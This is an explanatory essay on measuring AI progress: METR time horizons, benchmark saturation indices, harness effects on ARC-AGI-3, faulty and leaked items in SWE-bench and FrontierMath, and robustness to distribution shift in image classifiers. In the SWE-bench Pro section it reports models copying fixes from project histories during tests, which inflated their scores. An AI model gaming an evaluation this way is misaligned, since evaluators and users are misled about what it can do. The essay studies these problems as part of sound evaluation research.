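- 80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes

When an agent with a four-hour horizon completes a task, it usually takes much less time than a person would, so the horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for four hours.

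METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a fitting mistake had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In the uncorrected January data, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Sinha and colleagues had this kind of growth in mind, since the horizon can keep doubling steadily even as gains in accuracy per step shrink.

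METR has since run short of long tasks. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of them. As of October 2026, Mythos was still the last model on the chart, so the chart cannot show whether the doubling has continued.

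The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

### The gap between the 80% and 50% horizons

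Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connected METR's results to the step formula. He proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need to do the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. The 80% horizon would be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

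Claude Opus 4.5 fits the assumption of constant risk much less well. METR's first estimates of its time horizon, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. Constant risk would have given an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half.

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Even though the risk of failure is constant within every task, the 50% horizon for the whole set is about 170 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 22 minutes, a ratio of 0.13. The model can reach 50% by succeeding almost entirely on easy tasks, but to reach 80% it must also succeed at most of the hard ones, which it can only do when they are short.

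METR's repeated runs show this kind of variation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Across the models in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the chance of success had depended only on how long the task takes a person.

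The way METR fits the curve may also widen the gap. METR (2026) notes as a limitation that the whole curve has only two parameters, α and β, so the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. If a new model solves some very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

Other researchers read the gap as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton fitted curves that allow the risk of failure to change over time and found that it declined for every model. Ord accepted this in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and gave up his hypothesis of constant risk. He may have done so too soon, because Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever METR's curve gives a ratio of a quarter or less, a mixture of tasks with constant risk could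 have produced that ratio. A ratio of 0.09 is therefore not evidence that risk declines within a task.

Zhao then used the repeated runs to try to tell the two explanations apart, and found no model whose risk clearly declined. For several of the strongest models the risk seemed to rise, as it would if earlier errors made later ones more likely. But in the newer data this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times. A task's difficulty for AI might also grow faster than the time it takes a person, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

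Even the size of the gap is uncertain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled the variation between tasks explicitly and got an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes for the newest model in the data, apparently Claude Opus 4.5. A METR researcher replied that METR's own figure was by then 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model, but it gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's result was lower because Moss had included tasks whose human times were only estimates.

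### The dispute over the 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objects that METR's headline figure rests on a 50% success rate. Few employers would rely on somebody who failed at half of their assignments. Claude Opus 4.5 can appear capable of half a day's work or only half an hour's, depending on the success rate required.

METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate reliably, and its main defence is that the choice hardly affects the trend. Ord reports that in the original data the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, which is good evidence that the low bar did not create the exponential growth. This defence is less secure for later models. The two horizons grow at the same rate only if the ratio between them stays constant, and the 80% horizon was a much smaller fraction of the 50%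 horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Noisy results from one model cannot show that the growth rates now differ, but they are a reason to keep checking.

METR largely agrees with Marcus about what the figure means for users. In its note on limitations, METR warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more because failures have serious consequences and are hard to spot. A 50% success rate can already be useful where checking is quick. Suppose each task takes a person four hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the person redoes the half that fail, the average time per task drops from 240 minutes to 140.

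Marcus's objection is strongest for work that nobody can check easily, and the data are of almost no use there. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Extrapolating from the existing curves can't replace that measurement, because the result depends too much on the curve chosen. Assuming a constant risk of failure, Claude Opus 4.5's first 50% horizon implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a curve of METR's type drawn through its first 50% and 80% horizons implies about 7 seconds.

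## When a benchmark stops separating models

METR's chart ends at Claude Mythos Preview because METR has too few long tasks to measure anything stronger. Benchmarks with percentage scores can also stop separating the best models, once those models all score nearly the same. The argument's second premise is that this has already happened to the tests people use to compare the best systems.

### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

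Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, but they are close to the benchmark's ceiling only in saturation.

Scores on a benchmark can stagnate for years and then jump. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. Willison (2024) quotes its creator, François Chollet, as saying that scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Anyone who had dropped the benchmark that summer because every model failed it would have missed this improvement.

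Neither term refers to human performance. Models can all outperform people and still differ measurably from one another, and "human level" depends on which people the testers choose. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series, consists of small games without instructions. People with no preparation solved all of them, but the score also depends on efficiency, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The score on each level is (human moves / player's moves)², capped at 1, where "human moves" is the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A player who needs twice as many moves scores 25%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

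Saturation sometimes means that models have mastered a task. It can also mean that the test has too few questions to reveal the remaining differences between models, or that the questions models still fail are faulty. The scores look much the same in each case, so someone has to inspect the questions to find out which applies.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues built an index that runs from 0 to 1 and uses only three numbers from a leaderboard: the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n. The calculation has four steps.

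1. Replace n with an effective number of questions, n_eff = n^α, where α is between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the standard error of the gap between the two scores: SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff ).
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Convert the result into an index: exp(−R²).

If the top five models have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the sampling error, the index falls towards 0.

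When α is 1, the second step gives the ordinary standard error of the difference between two scores. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to look unsaturated merely because their standard errors were tiny. The drawback is that this treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32.

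Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 1,000 questions.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 32 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.2 points | 1.3 points |
| R | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| Index | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The study classifies an index of 0.9 or more as "very high" saturation and one from 0.01 to 0.3 as "low". The same leaderboard can therefore fall into either category, depending on α.

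Neither answer seems quite right. Setting α to 0.5 makes the sampling error more than five times too large, and setting it to 1 makes the index too low because the first and fifth scores are the extremes of a group. If five equally good models each took a separate test of this kind, luck alone would put the first about 1.65 standard errors ahead of the fifth on average, which gives an index of about 0.07. The 2-point gap in the example is no larger than that, so the benchmark cannot separate these five models, even though their index of 0.09 falls in the "low" range.

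Akhtar and colleagues work through five real benchmarks. The last two columns below apply their formulas to the same data with α at 1.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index, α = 0.5 | R, α = 1 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 | under 0.001 |
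| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 | under 0.001 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top model leads the fifth by five questions out of 500. Luck could easily explain that gap and the one on LiveBench. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the gap on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, yet that benchmark still counts as highly saturated, with a default index of 0.77.

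The larger error term has some justification, because leaderboard scores also vary with the wording of the prompt and the software around the model, and the ordinary standard error ignores both. But nothing in the study shows that taking the square root of n correctly accounts for them.

The index also doesn't measure how close the leading models are to the ceiling, which is half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench gets 0.99 although its leaders score only about 79%, which the study describes as stagnation. A high index shows that the leaders' scores are close together, but a reader has to look at the scores to see whether they are near the highest possible score.

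### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks from developers' technical reports and the research literature. The index was 0.7 or above for 29 of them and 0.9 or above for 14. Since the default setting inflates the error on large tests, the 29 probably include some that do separate their leaders. Only 11 of the 60 stay in the same category when α changes from 0.5 to 1. The order of the benchmarks changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence of how benchmarks compare in saturation than of how many are saturated.

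In a regression that included all the benchmarks' recorded properties, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of the index. The index was higher for older benchmarks and lower for those with more questions.

The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. With α at 0.5, a test with ten times as many questions and the same scores has an R about 1.8 times as large, and therefore a lower index. More questions do help separate models, but the regression was bound to find some effect of size.

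Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues think developers keep optimising for the same fixed target until their scores converge, though they say their data cannot establish the cause. The 42.9% may be the more striking figure, because it means many benchmarks saturate within two years.

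The study detected no protection against saturation from several features that benchmark designers often rely on. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and tests with varied wording did not differ significantly in saturation from those built on a template. Multilingual tests seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also newer, averaging 33 months old compared with 49.

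Private test sets, whose questions the designers keep secret, did no better than public ones at resisting saturation either, but the sample had only four of them. Even if private and public benchmarks were equally likely to saturate, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. A simple comparison of rates could therefore hardly have shown a protective effect, even if secrecy worked very well.

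Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age, and they name ARC-AGI as one that had stayed unsaturated despite years of exposure. By July 2026, however, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Both results only matched earlier top scores.

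### How quickly hard tests fill up

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. The consultancy Digital Applied reports in a blog post, *FrontierMath v2* (2026), that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 88% on a version just corrected by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark.

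| Benchmark | Released | Early best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 90.4% (July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 88% (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists the early results: 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. He remarked that if the trend continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later in July, and in early September GPT-6 Astra achieved the scores shown in the table.

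The second premise holds for many established tests, but it fails for each new hard test until models catch up. The established tests don't support the first premise, because scores on them neared the maximum as models improved rapidly.

An index based on the top five models can also fail to detect when a test can no longer separate models. ARC-AGI-3's top two models scored 62.7% and 30.2%, so the index would be almost zero. But in one test setup, GPT-6 Astra had already reached the ceiling, so the test could not have shown that another model was better.

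### The harness behind a score

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at about $19,000. Both scores come from the same model on the same day and differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it decides to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can still use its earlier work.

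The harness determined whether the benchmark could distinguish between settings of one model. With the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%, but with the Provider Adapter, every setting in that range scored between 98.4% and 99.9%.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the public games with the memory settings it uses in its own products, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

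ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, used a plain harness because it wanted to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. In an earlier trial with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had hand-crafted a harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

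That rule seems sensible, though it leaves two legitimate scores for different purposes. The Provider Adapter result is more informative for customers who will use a product with its memory switched on, while the Standard result is better suited to comparing companies' models under the same conditions. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% would mix the two kinds of result.

### Faulty items and leaked answers

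Many benchmarks have a ceiling below 100% because some of their items are faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the bug was fixed. The model's fix counts as correct if the code then passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 of them.

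The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct repairs because they required details that the bug report did not specify. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the report never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that were not in the report, for example because the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the task described only one.

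OpenAI chose these tasks because models often failed them, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share is still 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score about 84%, so the leaders, at 80.9%, had little room to improve.

Faulty tasks also distort the results more as models improve. Those 82 tasks can account for at most 23% of failures for a model that scores 30%, but up to 86% for one that scores 80.9%.

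Some models nonetheless passed tasks that looked almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not clearly ask for. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone.

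Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. If a hidden test requires a function name that isn't in the bug report, a model can pass only by guessing or remembering the name. Once models have solved most of the fair tasks, further gains come increasingly from memory.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. In July it withdrew that recommendation. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers identified 249. A separate audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's higher count also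 includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. To reach 80.3%, a model must have passed at least a third of them. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, since the engineers judged that insufficient checking was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

Others may have passed because models looked up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching some models copying fixes from the projects' own histories. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, relays a similar finding from Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. When Cursor sealed off those histories and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model finds the answer during the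 test rather than in its training data, so this is not strictly contamination, but it inflates the score in the same way.

FrontierMath contained errors even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final share of problems with errors as 42%. According to a count on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

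According to Digital Applied, the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models mostly unchanged. If so, the errors distorted estimates of how much mathematics the models could do more than judgments about which model was best. The correction also cannot explain most of the rise on Tier 4 from about 5% to 88%, because Epoch changed or removed only 19 of the tier's 50 problems.

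Careful expert review missed these errors in both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. They came to light in 2026 partly because AI models had become good enough to help find them. OpenAI makes this point about its audit of SWE-bench Pro, where investigator agents could run the tests, read the surrounding code and compare failed attempts.

### Prolonging a benchmark's life

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger test sets, regular updates, published uncertainty and a plan for retirement. Each addresses a different problem.

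Larger test sets reduce sampling error. To distinguish a model at 92% from one at 90%, a tester needs about 1,600 questions if each model answers a separate sample, and fewer if both answer the same questions. Writing that many is feasible for school mathematics but not for research-level problems, of which Epoch has 43. More questions of the same difficulty also don't help once every leading model gets nearly all of them right, so designers have to write harder ones. If 16% of the tasks are unfair, adding more from the same source reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the error caused by unfair tasks.

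New questions deal with contamination, since a model cannot have memorised a problem written after its training ended. Scores can still cluster, because models of equal ability will do equally well on the new questions. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly and still has the highest index of the five benchmarks in the table. Akhtar and colleagues say the same of LiveCodeBench, but its result depends heavily on α. Updates also make old and new scores hard to compare unless somebody retests the older models.

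Keeping test questions private can keep the answers out of the training data, and OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. Private benchmarks have been found to saturate too, but this is not a reason to abandon them, because models can improve enough to saturate a test without having seen its answers.

It also cannot stop developers from training on similar material. Claude Opus 5 was the first leading model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credits the model's score on that test to stronger reasoning, but The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern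 fits training on games of the same type, though Witness is only one small benchmark and he cannot see what data Anthropic used. His comparison is still a good way to check whether a gain extends beyond the format of a famous test.

Publishing confidence intervals takes almost no work and would stop people from treating a one-point lead on MATH-500 as progress. The intervals do not cover faulty questions or differences between harnesses, so testers have to report those separately. ARC Prize sets a useful example by listing each score with its harness, effort setting and cost.

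Akhtar and colleagues also want the creators of a benchmark to decide in advance what would lead them to revise or retire it. SWE-bench shows why this is needed. OpenAI, whose own models compete on these tests, recommended SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, when other developers already had reason to treat it as the standard. The problem is worse for regulators because, as Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn in slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, officials often cannot update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

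A saturated benchmark need not be retired completely, because saturation depends on which models are compared. A test that no longer separates the leading models may still separate small, cheap ones, and a developer can keep running it to check that a new version has not lost an old ability.

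## Whether accuracy carries over to new data

Even a benchmark with fair questions and no leaked answers measures accuracy only on data like its own. The argument's fourth premise is that improving accuracy does not automatically improve robustness. If that is right, a developer could keep raising a test score without helping users whose data look different. Researchers have tested the premise most thoroughly on image classifiers, mainly between 2019 and 2021, by running hundreds of existing models on new sets of images.

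### Kinds of distribution shift

A data source gives every pair of an input x and a correct answer y some probability, which breaks into parts in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. Researchers name most shifts after the part that changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
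|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x) | A speech recogniser trained on American voices gets British users |
| Label shift | The share of each answer, P(y) | A screening tool tested on hospital patients, half of them ill, moves to a clinic where 2% are ill |
| Concept shift | The relation between input and answer, P(y \| x) | Tax law changes, and the same invoice now belongs in another category |
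| Subpopulation shift | The mix of groups | Applicants under 25 grow from a tenth of a lender's customers to half |

Suppose the screening tool detects 95% of ill people and clears 85% of healthy ones. In the hospital, its accuracy is 90%, and 86% of the people it flags are ill. In the clinic, its accuracy falls only five points, to 85%, but just 11% of the people it flags are ill, because healthy people vastly outnumber ill ones there.

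The lender's system might be right about 95% of older applicants and 75% of younger ones. Its overall accuracy would then fall from 93% to 85% as the share of younger applicants grew, even though its accuracy within each group stayed the same. A developer who knows the accuracy for each group and the new mix of applicants can calculate this drop in advance. Concept shift is harder to anticipate because the right answers can change while the inputs look the same.

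Real shifts usually combine several of these. A new hospital may have different scanners, different patients and a different share of ill people.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers had been tuning models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost ten years when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the scores would hold up on new images. The team tried to avoid any shift in the data by collecting the new images in the same way as the originals.

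For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr, the site that had supplied the original pictures, and used ones uploaded in a similar period. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to look at grids of 48 pictures and select those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included pictures from the original test, so the team could measure how often workers selected those. For each class, they chose new pictures with a similar spread of selection frequencies, and they removed mislabelled ones by hand. The new ImageNet test, now known as ImageNet-V2, had 10,000 images, and their new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000.

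Every model did worse on the new images.

| Model | Benchmark | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best on the original | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| Random features, an older method | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| PyramidNet, the best on the original | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

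Typical drops on ImageNet were 11 to 14 points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed, though. ResNet-152 came 21st on both versions of ImageNet and AlexNet came 64th on both, while PNASNet slipped from first to third. A straight line predicted the new ImageNet scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model at 60% on the old test should get 46.4% on the new one, a drop of 13.6 points. At 80% it should get 68.6%, a drop of 11.4. Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.69 points. This is what the paper means by no diminishing returns. Years of competition on the same test images had produced gains that carried over to other images. The finding does not concern how much data or compute a gain requires.

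### Why the scores fell

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

old test error − new test error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap

- adaptivity gap = old test error − expected error on the old source
- distribution gap = expected error on the old source − expected error on the new source
- sampling gap = expected error on the new source − new test error

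Sampling error is the easiest explanation to rule out, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either side of the score, and accuracy fell by 11 points.

The adaptivity gap is the accuracy lost on new data because models were tuned on the test images. If it were large, it should have grown over the years, since later models had been through more rounds of tuning, and their gains on the old test would have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues found that the gains were larger on the new test, and they suggest two reasons why tuning may have done little harm. Researchers may in effect have kept only changes that clearly beat the previous best, which limits how much information about the test set can leak into the models. The models may also have been too similar to one another for anyone to find one that fitted the test images by chance.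 But the results cannot rule out a loss from tuning that lowers every model's score on new data by the same amount.

The remaining explanation is that the two sources differ, despite the care taken to match them. The team tested this by building two more sets from the same pool of photographs, using different selection rules.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change from the original score |
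|---|---|---|
| Match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet the average score varies by 14 points between them. That is about the gap between the best network in the study and the weakest ones that came after AlexNet. The most likely explanation is that people agree more readily about easy pictures, and that small differences in how workers judged the images gave the new test slightly more hard ones. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored images by how easily a model confuses their classes, and similarly found that a larger share of confusable images was a major source of the drops in accuracy.

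The new images are apparently not much harder for people. Recht and colleagues found no significant fall in human accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images, and later work found that people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

An accuracy figure can depend heavily on a detail few readers would think to ask about, such as how many workers had to agree on a picture's label, but the ranking of models held when these details changed.

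### Effective robustness

A model that beats its rivals on ImageNet-V2 may be robust, or it may just be a better classifier that beats them on everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate these by asking whether a model does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts. They call the difference effective robustness:

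effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test score

The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary models. By Recht and colleagues' line, a model with 80% on ImageNet should get 68.6% on ImageNet-V2. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their line to log-odds instead of percentages, which changes the predictions a little.)

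Effective robustness alone can make a harmful change look good. Suppose a training method takes a model from 80% to 70% on the old test and from 68.6% to 60% on the new one. The line predicts 57.5% for a model at 70%, so the method has given it 2.5 points of effective robustness while making it worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data with the method minus accuracy without it, or −8.6 points here. They want a useful method to score above zero on both measures.

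The example is close to what happened with adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand tiny changes an attacker makes to an image to fool it. On a test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5, so a user would have been better off with the ordinary model.

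Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Many of the settings were synthetic shifts, in which software adds noise, blur, fake fog or adversarial changes to existing pictures. Seven were natural shifts, which use only unaltered images, such as ImageNet-V2 or photographs of household objects in unusual positions. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce, and most work on robustness had relied on them.

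Robustness to image corruptions and adversarial attacks mostly failed to carry over to natural shifts. Among models not trained in the standard way, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Most of the 86 models built to be robust gained little or nothing on the natural shifts.

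Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but only slightly. In one of the best results, a model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same collection did no better than expected. Changing the number of ImageNet training images affected accuracy but not effective robustness, which suggests that the variety of the data may matter more than the amount.

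In one exception, a method that distorts training images in many ways produced 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Evidently, a method can help with a shift in the data that resembles what it trains a model to handle.

A related field, domain generalization, trains a model on data from several sources so that it will work on data from a source it has not seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared the field's algorithms on seven datasets under equal conditions and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best of them. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), most of the gains earlier papers reported came from inconsistent evaluation.

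These results weaken the case for moving effort from accuracy to robustness. In 2020, raising ordinary accuracy was the dependable way for a developer to get better results on photographs like those in ImageNet-V2, and most specialised robustness methods would have been a waste of time. The gap between the two tests remained, but nobody knew how to close it by working on robustness directly.

### Accuracy on the line

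It was still possible that this pattern was peculiar to ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on the source they were trained on with their accuracy on a different one. Older theory offered only a limit on how far apart the two could be:

|accuracy on D − accuracy on D′| ≤ distance between D and D′

If the distance is large, this allows nearly any result. Two models with the same ordinary accuracy could do very differently on D′.

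In most of the cases Miller and colleagues studied, the models instead lay on a nearly straight line once accuracies were converted to probits. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Like log-odds, probits have no upper limit. The R² in the table below is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

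| Trained on | Tested on | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | A newer rebuilt test, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |

Older methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same lines as modern networks. Training for longer, changing a model's size or adding more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not above it.

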